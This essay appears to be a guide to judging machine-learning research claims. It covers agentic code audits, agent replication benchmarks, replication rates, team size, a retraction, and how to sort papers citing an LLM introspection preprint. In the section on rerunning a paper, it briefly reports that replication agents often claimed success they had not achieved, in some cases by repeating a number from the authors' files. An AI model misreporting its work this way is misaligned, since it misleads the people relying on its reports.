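Comparing a paper with its code takes less work than repeating its experiments. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues built an agent called AuditOwl to do this and tried it on 100 randomly chosen NeurIPS 2025 papers with experiments. Code was available for 87. In those, the agent found 609 discrepancies, a median of 7 per paper, and rated 388 of them as medium or high in severity. Many were missing code or code that did something other than what the paper described. AuditOwl could find the code behind every result it tried to trace for only 8% of the papers.

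The findings seem mostly right. Eleven machine learning researchers checked 120 of them and judged 1.7% incorrect and another 8.3% trivial. But a correct finding doesn't always affect the paper's conclusion. For example, if the script that draws a figure is missing, nobody can trace the figure, but it may still be accurate.

The same caution applies to counts of errors in the text. 程 describes a checker built on GPT-5 that flagged at least one objective error in 99.2% of papers from leading AI venues. Far fewer papers had an error that might change how one reads the results (30.8% for NeurIPS). A checker that flags nearly every paper can't help a reader choose between them unless it also identifies which errors matter.

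Some mismatches concern a paper's central claims or results. In SAI's audit, one paper advertised a method that trains only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but 6.31% were trained in the released model, about eight times as many. Another had a table of scores from a judge model that appears nowhere in the released code.

### Failures that aren't the paper's fault

An attempt may fail because the claim is false or because the agent made mistakes. Salunkhe and colleagues sorted their 400 attempts by what went wrong. In 63, the agent implemented the method itself and never checked any part of it against the paper's numbers. In 46 it ran the wrong experiment, and in 31 it broke down before producing any numbers. None of these attempts is evidence for or against the paper's claim.

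Missing software can also hinder replication. Several of MiniMax's attempts failed because packages weren't available for the type of processor in the researchers' cluster. DeepSeek had the same problem and on one paper solved it by building the package from source. A stronger agent would presumably solve more of these problems. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, so the replication rates they report are probably well below what the best agents could achieve by the end of 2026.

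In the remaining 76 attempts, the agent followed the paper faithfully and still missed the target. Nobody can explain these failures, which might be due to a mistake by the agent, a different random seed, different hardware or an error in the paper. To tell these causes apart, a skilled person would have to repeat the same experiments on the same machines, which nobody has done.

Money was not the obstacle in this benchmark. Unsuccessful attempts used 29% of their computing budget on average, so most of the agents gave up with plenty left. Money was probably more of an obstacle in the Hugging Face challenge. *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026), Hugging Face's public announcement, offered $20 of computing credit to each of the first 750 participants. Some will have added their own money, but $20 is far less than $8,900.

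People with small budgets run smaller versions of the experiment. Hugging Face's instructions for agents, also titled *Reproducing ICML 2026*, asked for at least one substantial run per claim where feasible, and for a "toy" label on anything much smaller. In *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, JIghomena submitted an entry for a paper about a way of running language models on very long texts. The entry gave a small Claude model ten maths problems, twice each, and reported that it solved 30% of them. This test has no bearing on the paper's method, though the entry did label its results as toy-scale.

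The instructions also let agents replace the paper's model with a similar open one if the model wasn't the research contribution. This is often reasonable for a paper about a training trick. But if the paper makes a claim about what happens inside a particular model, a test on another model is an extension rather than a replication, and a failure may only mean that the two models differ.

SAI's agents reproduced 28% to 30% of the claims in the median paper, depending on how many checkable claims a paper needed to be included. The median rose to between 42% and 50% after SAI excluded experiments that hadn't run, had stopped early or had needed more hardware than SAI had. These rough figures suggest that a good part of the original shortfall came from unfinished experiments. But about half the claims in a typical paper still didn't reproduce when the experiments did run, which seems like a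 real problem for papers that had won some of the most selective spots in the field.

Some studies can never be repeated. Four of SAI's papers relied on models that are no longer online. Studies of commercial chatbots will also become unrepeatable whenever a company retires the version the researchers used.

Claims of falsification need as much checking as claims of success. Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026) lists a $500 prize for the best falsification or negative result. The prize is a good way to get people to look for errors, but it also gives them a reason to see errors that aren't there. The organisers rechecked the falsifications, and Abid reports that some were wrong.

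### When the number matches and the conclusion doesn't follow

A successful rerun shows that the authors' files produce the number they reported. This rules out some problems, such as a typing error or an invented table, but it doesn't show that the number supports the conclusion.

In the satellite photograph example, the paper claims that its method *improves* on earlier ones, but an agent that gets 79.42% has confirmed only the new method's accuracy. If the authors gave the older methods poor settings, the improvement could be illusory and the rerun would still pass.

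Rerunning the same experiments would not reveal several of the problems found in the Hugging Face challenge. In one paper, padding tokens (filler that makes all the inputs in a batch equally long) had distorted the evaluation, and anyone who reruns that evaluation will get the same distorted score. In another, the code used a different loss function (the quantity that training is meant to minimize) from the one in the paper's theory. The code gives the reported results, but they are results for a different method. A third problem was that experiments were too short to reach the point where counterexamples appear, so repeating them at the same length would miss the counterexamples again.

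A paper can get its numbers wrong and its conclusion roughly right. The challenge entry *Falsification logbook* marked all six claims of a paper on relational reasoning as falsified, after a few seconds of arithmetic on the paper's own tables and without running a language model. The paper said that performance on one set of tasks falls by 45% as the tasks get harder, but its own data show a fall of 35%. The authors should correct that error. Performance still falls a lot on the harder tasks, though, and a reader who saw only "6 of 6 falsified" would think otherwise.

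Rerunning an experiment is least able to confirm claims that depend on how a term is defined, such as the claim that a model introspects, because researchers can get the same result and still disagree about what counts as introspection.

### The social sciences for comparison

Machine learning has no project on the scale of SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), which published its main results on the social sciences in April 2026. SCORE began in 2019 and, according to The New York Times (2026), grew to 865 researchers who analysed 3,900 papers from 2009 to 2018.

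SCORE tested whether reanalysing the original data gives the original result, and whether a new study of the same claim finds the same thing. BITSS's *Research-grade AI* reports that the researchers could reanalyse the data for only 143 of 600 sampled papers. Of those 143, 74% gave at least approximately the published result, and 54% gave it precisely. SCORE also ran new studies of 274 claims from 164 papers, and 151 of the claims (55%) held up. With each paper counted once, the rate was about half.

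The machine learning projects mostly addressed the first question, so RECLAIM's 41% should be compared with 74% and 54%, not 55%. The machine learning figure is lower, but it would be rash to conclude that machine learning papers are less trustworthy than psychology papers. SCORE relied on human researchers, while RECLAIM used mid-range agents that got one try each, and reanalysing a survey is usually easier than getting somebody else's neural network to run.

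Nobody has measured, across a large sample, how often machine learning claims hold up on new models and new data. The rates above are also for machine learning in general, and papers about model internals may do better or worse. A starting probability of around a half seems defensible for whether a typical empirical claim will hold up, or a bit lower if the paper is vague about its settings, but this is a judgement and the studies don't establish it.

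### Repeating a result in an afternoon

A reader with a coding agent can try to replicate a paper instead of relying on averages. The attempts in RECLAIM cost about $12 each, compared with SAI's estimate of $8,900. Most of the difference arises because SAI's estimate covers everything in a paper, while Salunkhe and colleagues looked for the cheapest experiment that still tests the paper's main claim.

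Suppose a preprint reports that adding a certain steering vector makes language models refuse harmless requests. It tests five models on eight sets of prompts, and in the smallest model, whose weights anyone can download, refusals rise from 5% to 80%. The smallest experiment that would test the claim is to run that model on a hundred of the prompts, with and without the vector. A third run, with a random vector of the same length, takes little extra compute and shows whether any vector of that length would have the same effect.

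Before the agent starts, the reader should write down which model and prompts to use, what counts as a refusal, and which results will count as a match. With 100 prompts, chance can move an 80% rate by about 8 points either way, and the paper's own figure has some error too, so 70% to 90% would be a sensible range for a match. The reader can also set a range for failure, such as anything below 40%, and treat results in between as inconclusive. Without these ranges, a reader who sees 58% can easily decide they had expected it all along.

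If the authors have released code, the agent should first run their main script unchanged. At least 58 of the 73 successful attempts in RECLAIM ran the authors' own script, compared with about half of the failures. Comparing the settings in the released files with those in the paper also helps, because they differed for 7 of the 100 papers in RECLAIM, and an agent that uses the wrong ones will measure the wrong thing.

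If there is no code, the agent has to write its own, and it should check each piece against something in the paper before going on. The obvious check here is the 5% refusal rate with no vector added. If the model already refuses 30% of the requests without the vector, something is wrong with the prompts or with how the agent counts refusals, and the agent should fix that before testing the vector. Agents skipped this check in those 63 attempts.

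Reading the logs is the step people are most likely to skip. An agent's closing report needs checking, because agents in RECLAIM claimed success far more often than they achieved it. The log should contain the exact commands, their output and how long they took, as Hugging Face required of its participants. The reader can then find where the final number first appears and check that it came from a script that loaded the right model and ran all the prompts. In 9 of the RECLAIM attempts, the agent had only repeated a number that came with the authors' files. A run that finishes in four seconds when it should have taken twenty minutes is also a bad sign.

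It also helps to have the agent save every answer the model gave. Recomputing the refusal rate from the saved answers takes a few lines of code, and reading twenty of them takes five minutes. The reading might show that perhaps half of the "refusals" are gibberish that an automatic grader misclassified. The refusal rate would then match the paper's, but the paper's claim would be doubtful.

If the number doesn't match, the reader should write to the authors, attach the log and ask what is different. Raff's experience suggests that a reply often determines whether the replication succeeds, and the authors may know at once which setting is missing from the paper.

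## What the number of authors tells you

Once a reader has written down the claim and a starting probability, the author list is the quickest thing to check. Many people distrust a striking paper with only one author, and they have some good reasons. Co-authors can catch one another's errors, and each has a reputation to lose, which gives them a motive to stop a paper that is wrong. Someone working alone may never have had to defend the result to anybody before posting it, and a preprint has not been checked by referees.

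### How many people checked the work

Suppose a preprint contains a serious error, and each person who checks the work has a 30% chance of finding it. If the checkers find or miss it independently, the probability that at least one of $n$ checkers finds it is $1 - 0.7^n$. That is 30% for one checker, 51% for two and 83% for five. On these figures, the error would be much less likely to go unnoticed in a paper with five authors than in a paper with one.

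But $n$ is the number of people who checked, which may be far below the number of authors. Only someone who opens the code can find a bug in it. If two people on a ten-author paper worked on the code and the other eight read the draft, the chance of finding a bug is 51%. All ten may have checked the argument, so the reasoning could be sound even if the numbers are wrong.

Co-authors' checks are also unlikely to be independent. Co-authors have often trained in the same group, they use the same software, and they all want the result to hold. If the whole team trusts an automatic grader that counts gibberish as refusals, adding another author who trusts it won't help them catch the error.

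Suppose nobody on the team would notice half of the possible errors, because everyone shares the assumption behind them. A single checker who finds each of the other errors with probability 0.6 still has a 0.3 chance of finding any given error. The chance that at least one of $n$ checkers finds it is then $0.5 \times (1 - 0.4^n)$.

| People who checked | Chance of finding the error if they are independent | Chance if half of all errors are invisible to the whole team |
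|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 42% |
| 5 | 83% | 49% |
| 17 | 99.8% | 50% |

The inputs are invented, but other inputs would give a similar pattern. When team members share blind spots, the second checker adds 12 percentage points and the next fifteen together add 8. One outsider who doesn't share the team's assumption could help more than all fifteen.

### Studies of team size

The evidence closest to a machine learning preprint is Raff's finding that author count made no significant difference to which papers he could reimplement. The p-value was 0.497, so if author count had nothing to do with success, a difference at least as large as the one he saw would turn up about half the time. (His own paper has one author.)

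Raff's null result makes a large advantage for big teams unlikely, but a small one could easily exist. As a rough illustration, suppose that half of his 255 papers had few authors and half had many. With an overall success rate of 63.5%, chance alone could easily move the gap between the two halves by 12 points in either direction. If papers with many authors really did succeed 10 points more often, a study of this size would detect the gap only about four times in ten, compared with about nine times in ten for a 20-point gap. Raff's study also tested how well papers described their methods, so even if teams are no better than lone authors at that, they might still be better at avoiding false claims.

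*Meta-assessment of bias in science* (Fanelli, Costas and Ioannidis, 2017), a much larger study covering all the sciences, did find a relation. Fanelli and colleagues collected 3,042 meta-analyses, which pool the published results on one question. Their main analysis used 1,910 of these, with more than 33,000 individual results. Among studies in the same meta-analysis, those by larger teams tended to report smaller effects, and those by teams spread over many countries for their size tended to report larger ones. The analysis adjusted for the precision of each study, so the relation with team size isn't simply due to big teams using bigger samples.

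They take this as support for the idea that people who work closely together monitor one another's work, though they call their measures "very indirect proxies" for that. On one measure, the distance between the authors' addresses, effects should have been larger at greater distances but were smaller in the main analysis. That result disappeared in all the other versions of the analysis.

An effect larger than other studies found is also only a hint of exaggeration, since the study may have used a better design. Sample size is a better guide than author count to whether an effect is inflated, and a reader can usually find it in the same paper. The tendency of small studies to report large effects accounted for about 27% of the variation in the results that Fanelli and colleagues collected. None of the other bias patterns they measured this way, such as the tendency of early studies to overestimate,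 accounted for more than 1.2%.

If teams are more reliable because their members check one another, papers whose analysis involved two people should contain fewer mistakes. Veldkamp, Nuijten and colleagues (2014) tested this on 697 articles from six leading psychology journals in *Statistical Reporting Errors and Collaboration on Statistical Analyses in Psychological Science*. They surveyed the articles' authors about who ran the analysis, who wrote up the results and who checked them. They then used a program that recomputes p-values from the other numbers in an article. One article reported p < 0.03 for a result whose correct p-value was 0.47.

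The program could read the statistics in 430 of the articles, and 63% of those had at least one p-value that didn't fit the numbers beside it. In 20%, at least one was so far off that it might have changed whether a result counted as significant. Veldkamp and colleagues had predicted, in a plan they posted before the survey, that articles with two or more people on the analysis would have fewer errors, but they found no such relation.

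This comes closer to testing the mechanism than anything in Raff's study or Fanelli's, and the mechanism failed the test. But only 210 articles had both readable statistics and an author who answered the survey. The errors were also clerical, and a co-author who spots a confused argument may not notice a mistyped number. Most importantly, the survey asked whether a second person had been involved, and a colleague can be involved by reading a results table and finding it convincing, without redoing the analysis that would reveal a wrong number. Veldkamp and colleagues recommend a stricter practice, in which at least two people run the analysis independently and compare their results.

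Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, trained a statistical model to predict the outcomes of 131 replications in psychology and economics, 56 of which had succeeded. Author count was one of many inputs, along with sample size, citations and how the experimenters paid their subjects. The model was right about 70% of the time, compared with 57% for always predicting failure. In their abstract, they single out sample size, effect size and whether the claim was about one variable or an interaction between two, but not author count. They describe the model, which was based on only 131 cases, as a proof of concept.

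One very large study found that team size was related to exaggeration, while two smaller studies found no benefit from extra authors or extra analysts. The simplest reading is that teams have a real advantage, but one too small to detect without tens of thousands of results. Big teams may also do better for reasons unrelated to checking, such as having the money for a statistician. None of these studies looked at claims about model internals.

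### Whether eminent authors are a safer bet

Readers also look at who the authors are. Fanelli and colleagues found that researchers who publish a lot or whose papers attract many citations were no more likely to exaggerate than others. The last author is often the head of the laboratory, and the most productive and most cited last authors were less likely to exaggerate. Last authors early in their careers and first authors who had ever had a paper retracted reported somewhat larger effects.

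When a famous result fails to replicate, its defenders sometimes say that the replicators weren't skilled enough. In *No relationship between researcher impact and replication effect*, Protzko and Schooler (2020) compared the results of 100 replications of five well-known psychology experiments with each replicator's h-index, a score that rises with the number of papers a researcher has published and how often others cite them. The scores ranged from 0 to 54 and didn't predict who would find the effect.

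Most of that evidence is weaker than it looks. In four of the five experiments, the replications taken together found no effect, and no amount of skill lets a researcher find an effect that doesn't exist. The fifth is more informative. It tested whether describing a face makes people worse at recognizing it, and 23 laboratories between them confirmed that it does. Eminent replicators got about the same effect there as beginners. (Schooler had discovered that effect himself in 1990.)

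Other research has found that expert replicators succeed more often. *A metric of knowledge as information compression reflects reproducibility predictions* attributes this mainly to their choosing studies that are more likely to replicate. A reader therefore shouldn't dismiss a failed replication just because the person who ran it is unknown.

These findings are compatible, because Fanelli and colleagues studied researchers who reported original results, while Protzko and Schooler studied replicators. The first study is more relevant to a new preprint, and it found at most a slight advantage for an eminent senior author.

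### Seventeen authors and a retraction

In November 2023 *Nature Human Behaviour* published "High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable". Its *Retraction Note* (Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues, 2024) lists 17 authors, a group with a great deal of experience of how research goes wrong. They included Protzko and Schooler, as well as the executive director of the Center for Open Science, which promotes preregistration, and a member of Data Colada, a group known for exposing flawed studies.

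Four laboratories each contributed four new findings and then tried to replicate all sixteen, using large samples and preregistered plans. The replications succeeded 86% of the time, compared with an average of about 50% in earlier projects. The paper credited the rigorous methods. The Center for Open Science's *The reforms are working* presented the result as a sign that the changes the Center had campaigned for were on the right track.

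The journal retracted the paper on 24 September 2024. According to the notice, which *An own-goal in replication science* (2024) quotes, the authors had misstated the hypotheses the project was designed to test. They hadn't preregistered the measures and analyses behind the claim in the title, although they wrote in the paper that they had. They had also chosen outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data, and reported the data and analyses incompletely.

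*Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, the critique by Bak-Coleman and Devezer that led to the investigation, explains that the project was originally meant to test whether merely studying a phenomenon makes its effect shrink in later studies. Replicability became the subject afterwards. Changing the subject in this way involves the same freedom to choose that inflates false positives, and the criticised paper itself recommends the standard remedy for that problem.

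In *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, Jessica (2024) describes the case as a computer scientist whom the journal asked to act as a reviewer late in its investigation. According to the paper, the laboratories had preregistered their pilot studies too, but she found only a handful of those plans. Before publication, two referees had complained that details of the pilots were missing. Jessica admits she may have been inclined to give such esteemed authors the benefit of the doubt. If the referees and editors felt the same way, the authors' standing may have made the errors harder to catch.

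"We are embarrassed by our elementary errors," the authors wrote in a response quoted by Hill (2024), in *Science paper about importance of scientific rigor retracted due to lack of it*. They said they would revise and resubmit the paper at the journal's invitation. One critic, commenting under Jessica's post, disagreed that this was an embarrassing mistake, saying the paper had obscured the study's original purpose and had omitted or moved to the supplement some results that didn't fit its conclusions.

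The problem was what the 86% figure meant and how the authors came to report it. The notice doesn't list invented data among its reasons, so rerunning their analysis would presumably give 86% again.

One case can't show that large teams are less reliable than small ones. Another commenter pointed out that a great many published papers have similar faults and that journals hardly ever retract them, and Jessica agreed that this one had received unusual scrutiny. But the case shows how badly the independence assumption can fail. Seventeen independent checkers, each with a 0.3 chance of finding an error, would all miss it about once every 400 times. Anyone on the team could have compared the preregistration with the paper.

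A third commenter suggested why nobody stopped it. Some authors may have done little more than contribute data, and it takes some courage to tell 16 colleagues that a paper bound for a leading journal has to wait. Having many reputations at stake was supposed to make a long author list safer, but it also makes objecting awkward.

### What to read besides the count

Author lists grow for reasons unrelated to checking the work. Researchers need publications to get jobs and promotions, and the other authors lose very little by adding a name. Heads of laboratories are often listed on whatever their laboratories produce. Others become authors by supplying data, money or access. One author of the retracted paper had been scientific director of the fund that sponsored it. At an AI company, the list may include engineers who trained the model or maintain the software that records its activations.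 These engineers deserve credit, but they may not have examined the experiment.

An author list can also be too short, so that counting names underestimates the size of the team. The paper by Fanelli and colleagues has three authors, and its contribution statement lists only one of them as having performed the research. Twelve research assistants, thanked in the acknowledgements, did most of the data collection.

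A contribution statement, when a preprint has one, is more informative than the author count. The useful details are who wrote the code, who ran the experiments, who analysed the results, and whether a second person repeated any of it. Veldkamp and colleagues report that at least two of them ran each analysis in their paper, which is more reassuring than the fact that it has five authors.

A reader learns much less from vague labels such as "validation". The contribution statement in the retracted paper listed 14 of the 17 authors under that label, but only three under formal analysis and two under writing the first draft. If a preprint has no such statement, the change history of its code often shows how many people worked on the code. A reader can also ask the authors who, apart from the first author, has run the experiment.

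The acknowledgements may name people outside the team who read the draft. It helps to know whether they work elsewhere and what they did. Someone who ran the code has tested more than someone who "provided helpful comments", and a known sceptic of the claim is a better reader than a friend. A name in the acknowledgements isn't an endorsement, because authors sometimes thank people who still think the paper is wrong.

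Financial interests are worth checking, but the evidence doesn't justify trusting a paper much less because of them. In the main analysis by Fanelli and colleagues, studies with authors from private companies reported no larger effects than others. A difference appeared only in a more conservative version of the analysis. Their data are of little use for judging AI companies, where researchers who publish on a model's internals often work for the firm that sells it. The firm may benefit if the model seems remarkable, but its staff may also be the only people with access to the activations.

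Interests can also be non-financial. The Center for Open Science had a cause to promote, and the retracted paper disclosed the position of the center's director. Readers can use a disclosure to work out which result the authors were hoping for, then check whether they ran the experiment most likely to contradict it.

It also helps to check whether the authors have used this method before, and what happened when others tested their earlier results. General fame is a poor guide to this. A celebrated roboticist training a probe for the first time may not know the ways it can mislead that someone who has trained hundreds has already seen. This advice rests on common sense, because none of the studies above measured experience with a particular method.

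### How much to deduct for a single author

We can use the error-catching arithmetic to make a rough estimate of the adjustment. Suppose that a fifth of all experiments contain a serious error before checking, and that a claim can't hold up if its experiment has one. A lone author who rechecks the work finds 30% of these errors, so 14% of single-author papers still have one. Five checkers with shared blind spots find 49%, which leaves serious errors in about 10% of their papers. So 86% of single-author papers are free of serious errors, compared with about 90% of papers with five checkers.

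If a reader would give the five-person team's claim a probability of 0.50, the same claim from a lone author should get $0.50 \times 0.86/0.90$, or about 0.48. If the five checkers were fully independent, which is rare, the lone author's figure would still only fall to 0.44. These inputs are guesses, but an effect of this size fits the evidence, because Raff's study would probably have missed it and a study as large as Fanelli's might find it.

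A deduction of two to six points is small compared with the 34 points the claim lost because of flexible settings in the earlier illustrative example. A reader with ten minutes to spare should use them to check how the researchers chose their settings.

The deduction is for a lack of checking, so it should shrink or disappear if somebody else checked the work. A lone author who thanks two outsiders for running the code has had more useful scrutiny than a team of ten in which only one person worked on the code. That team should get the full deduction. Lone authors can now have a coding agent compare the paper with the code before they post it, so author count is probably becoming a worse guide to how much a paper was checked. The introspection preprint has a single author, which on its own is a reason to take a few points off and to find out who else has tested the claim.

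## How to find and sort the papers that cite a preprint

People who test a published claim usually cite the paper that made it, so the list of citing papers is a good place to look for tests. Most of these papers won't have tested the claim, so the reader needs a reasonably complete list and a way to find the few that did.

### Collect the list from two indexes

Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar are free search engines for research papers, and both list the later works that cite a given paper. Each crawls the web and matches references in its own way, so their results differ. It's worth combining the two lists and removing the duplicates.

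An index may list versions of the same preprint as separate works. The introspection preprint was posted on Anthropic's website in October 2025 and on arXiv in January 2026. Some later papers cite the web page and others the arXiv entry, so an index that hasn't merged the two will show two incomplete lists of citing papers. The reader should open every entry under the title, including any conference version, and combine the lists. Searching for the exact title in quotation marks also finds papers whose references the index did not match.

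Citing papers can also change between versions. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), which tests the introspection claim on open models, first interpreted one of its control experiments differently, and a later appendix explains why that analysis was incomplete. Someone who read only the first version would rely on an argument that its authors have since revised.

A spreadsheet with one row per work is enough for tracking citing works. Each row should record the version, the model tested and whether the work shares an author with the preprint. Rasuli, Seyfzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Preprints in Neuroscience Scholarly Communication*, found that 17% of the 451 citing records they could trace were by authors citing their own preprints. *Where Do Your Citations Come From?* (2026) describes a free tool that separates citations by co-authors and departmental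 colleagues from those by independent researchers.

### Look where the indexes don't reach

In 2025, Vogel and Godet published two of the earliest tests of the introspection claim as web posts. Scholarly indexes often miss such posts, but *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) discusses both. Vogel got the detection result in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model. Godet found that a model could still detect added vectors better than chance when the task didn't call for a yes or no, which matters because adding a vector might just make a model more likely to say yes. Searching the web and the forums where AI researchers post would have found this work months before most of the papers.

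Another place to look is OpenReview, where several machine learning conferences publish their referees' reports and the authors' replies. If the preprint was submitted to one of these conferences, a referee may already have asked for the missing control, and the authors may have run it. The title may have changed between versions, so searching by author is safer.

If the authors released code on GitHub, the repository has a page of "issues", where users report problems. Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ReproRepo*, collected 7,553 issues about reproducibility from the repositories of 1,149 machine learning papers. They sorted the issues into four types:

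- *Crash immediate*: the code fails at startup, for example because a file is missing.
- *Crash late*: it fails partway through training or evaluation.
- *Silent wrong setup*: the released settings, data or scripts don't match what the paper describes, even if they run.
- *Silent wrong number*: the code runs to the end and gives results that disagree with the paper's.

Silent setup errors were the most common type, making up 52% to 59% of issues depending on the conference. In one example, a user asked whether a repository's test command was wrong, and another replied that it looked like a copy of the command for simulated data and didn't work on real data. Silent errors in the numbers matter most for judging a claim, and searching the issues for "reproduce", "results" and "paper" is a quick way to find them. The search should include closed issues, which made up more than half of the collection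 and may contain the authors' explanation.

A repository with no reported issues can still have problems. Li and colleagues started from 12,686 accepted papers and kept the 9% or so with at least one relevant issue, but many of the others had no usable repository or probably had few users. They also had a coding agent inspect three repositories with no reported issues. It found 18 possible problems, and the researchers judged 14 of them well supported.

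The same agent, Codex with GPT-5.5, can list suspected problems in a paper for about $1.26, without running any code. When it checked papers from ICLR 2026, another large conference, it raised a problem related to one that users had reported in 90% of them, and substantially the same problem in 60%. It was worse at finding wrong numbers than wrong setups, because a wrong number often shows up only when somebody runs the code.

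Some venues are dedicated to replications. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* made the long-running Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge an official track of the 2026 conference, open to successful, partial and failed replications. Submissions must first pass review at the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, which gives them a reproducibility certification that readers can look for. But the track only takes studies of work published in leading conferences and journals since 2025, so a claim that exists only as a preprint is unlikely to be covered there.

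Finally, a critique may not cite the preprint. To find such critiques, the reader can search for the claim in plain words together with "replicate", "fails" or "confound", as in "language model detects injected concept confound". It also helps to try other terms for the same idea, since some researchers write about "steering awareness" where the preprint has "introspection", and sceptics may call the same behaviour "anomaly detection".

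### Sort each work by what it does with the claim

A single sentence or table in a citing paper often shows what its authors did, but the title is a poor guide. The examples come from papers that cite the introspection preprint, including *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), *Latent Introspection* (2026) and *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026). The rows are in the order in which to open the papers.

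| What the work does | What gives it away |
|---|---|
| Contradicts the claim | A results table in which the model names the concept no more often with the vector than in control trials |
| Explains the result another way | *Can LLMs Introspect?* considers "a first-order sensitivity to irregularity that is subsequently reported" |
| Tests it on other models | *Latent Introspection*: "We replicate their core finding in an open-weight model (Qwen-32B)" |
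| Reruns it | A table with the published numbers beside new ones, and a link to the original authors' code |
| Uses its method | *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* describes building its measurement "on that concept-injection protocol" |
| Mentions it | The name appears once, in a list of related papers |

Papers that contradict the preprint come first because a sound contradiction would change the reader's confidence in the result the most. Papers that offer rival explanations come next, partly because researchers often have to reproduce a result before they can explain it, so one paper can provide evidence about both whether the result holds and why. Outsiders can't rerun this preprint's experiments on Claude, so the papers described as replications are extensions to open models.

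Papers that use the method are easy to skip but worth a quick check. Their authors had to get the method working on their own model first, so an early table or an appendix may show whether the original effect appeared in that model.

A paper can belong in more than one row. *Content-Agnostic* belongs under both "other models" and "explains the result another way". It argues that detecting a vector and naming the concept may be separate abilities, and it found that the result depends heavily on the prompt in the models it tested. But it repeated the experiment extensively and still found evidence of introspection beyond what its controls could explain, so filing it as a contradiction would misread it, even though it sounds like a refutation.

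It is also a mistake to stop reading at the word "replicate", because the same paper may report limits to the finding. *Latent Introspection* reports that both Qwen-32B and Llama-70B showed signs of detecting the vectors, so the basic finding extends to a second family of models. But giving the models a document with information relevant to introspection improved detection in Qwen-32B and lowered accuracy in Llama-70B from 75.2% to 37.9%, so advice on how to bring out the effect evidently doesn't carry over.

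Some citing papers that seem to test a preprint's claim test a different one. According to *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Rivera and Africa reported 95.5% detection with no false positives in a Qwen model that they had trained to notice steering. That result shows a model can learn to notice steering, but it is much weaker evidence about whether models can do so without such training, because the training may have created a mechanism just for that task.

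### How far to trust automatic labels

Two services offer some of this sorting. Scite, a subscription service, labels each citing sentence as supporting, contrasting or just mentioning the cited work. Semantic Scholar labels citations by whether they refer to a paper's background, methods or results, and marks some as "highly influential", as the University of Greater Manchester Library's *Citation Features in Semantic Scholar* explains.

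Scite labels nearly all the citing statements it classifies as "mentioning". Rasuli and colleagues ran a random sample of citations to preprints in neuroscience papers through it. Of the 865 citing statements it labelled, 805 (93%) were mentioning, 58 were supporting and 2 were contrasting. It couldn't classify another 585. Liu, in *Preprints 2*, reports a similar result for 606 preprints by University of Hong Kong researchers, with 10,721 mentioning statements, 571 supporting and 70 contrasting.

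The 93% is close to the average for the whole literature, which scite's developers put at 92.6%, so it doesn't show that researchers engage less with preprints than with other papers. The 93% may also be too high, because the tool can miss criticism.

Bakker, Theis-Mahon and Brown (2023), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of scite, a Smart Citation Index*, checked scite's labels for citations of retracted pharmacy papers in systematic reviews. Scite had labelled only 98 of the 324 citations, mostly because it lacked the other citations or their full text. It labelled 96 of the 98 as mentions, 2 as supporting and none as contrasting. The three librarians classified the same 98 as 39 mentions, 42 supporting citations and 17 contrasting ones.

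Two of scite's co-founders and two colleagues objected in *Reply to Bakker et al* (Rife, Nicholson and colleagues, 2025). They point out that the librarians counted a citation as contrasting if it noted the retraction or raised concerns about the research, whereas scite looks for evidence against the claim. By scite's definition, a sentence calling Wakefield's paper on vaccines and autism "now-discredited" is only a mention. They have a stake in the product, but they are right that 0 out of 17 isn't a fair measure of scite's accuracy by its own definition. Whichever definition is better, a reader looking for criticism wants to find a paper that points out a missing control, even without new data, and scite may well file it with the mentions.

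The label "contrasting" can also be too broad. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) instructs an AI labeller to apply it to any baseline that the citing paper improves upon, but beating an older method on a benchmark doesn't show that the older paper was wrong.

Semantic Scholar's influence label goes back to *Identifying Meaningful Citations* (Valenzuela, Ha and Etzioni, 2015). For that paper, an expert labelled 465 citations in computational linguistics as either incidental or important, meaning that the citing paper used or extended the cited work. Only 14.6% were important. The paper's classifier could find 90% of the important citations, and about 65% of the citations it flagged at that setting were important. In a list of 200 citing papers with the same proportions, it would flag about 40, of which 26 would be important, and miss 3 important ones. Semantic Scholar may have changed its method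 since.

The definition of "highly influential" is a bigger problem than the errors. Valenzuela and colleagues counted comparisons with the cited work as incidental, so a paper that tests a claim and finds problems with it could go unmarked. They also used shared authorship as a clue to importance, which may rank the authors' own follow-ups higher. The label is useful here mainly for finding papers that use a method. Readers can use either service's labels to choose which papers to open first, but shouldn't exclude papers based on them.

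### Two hundred papers in two hours

The reader can find which of the 200 papers deserve a proper reading without reading them all. The first pass takes about 15 seconds per paper, or 50 minutes in all. The reader searches each paper for the preprint's author, here "Lindsey", and for a distinctive phrase such as "concept injection". If the paper numbers its references, the reader also has to search for the preprint's number, because later sections may refer to it only as "[4]". If every hit is in the introduction or the reference list, the paper can usually go in the "mentions" row.

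Valenzuela and colleagues' results support this shortcut. They found that the number of times a paper cites another in each of its sections was the best single predictor of whether the citation was important. When this count alone was used to catch 90% of the important citations, about 37% of the citations it flagged were important. For 200 citing papers, that would leave about 70 to check.

As an exception, a paper should stay in if any hit is near "we replicate", "we follow" or "we build on", because authors sometimes say what they did in the related-work section, as in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*.

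The second pass takes 30 seconds per paper, or 35 minutes for all 70. The reader skips the prose and checks the results tables, figure captions and appendix headings to see whether the researchers ran an experiment on the claim. Perhaps a dozen papers will include one, but that is a guess, and for an obscure claim there may be none.

The reader spends two minutes on the methods and appendices of each of these papers, writes down the model, the controls and the main number, and puts the paper in its row. Failed attempts and awkward controls often end up in an appendix. Appendices can also save a lot of searching. For example, *Can LLMs Introspect?* has an appendix that is a short guide to replications and critiques of the introspection experiment, and lists three by other researchers.

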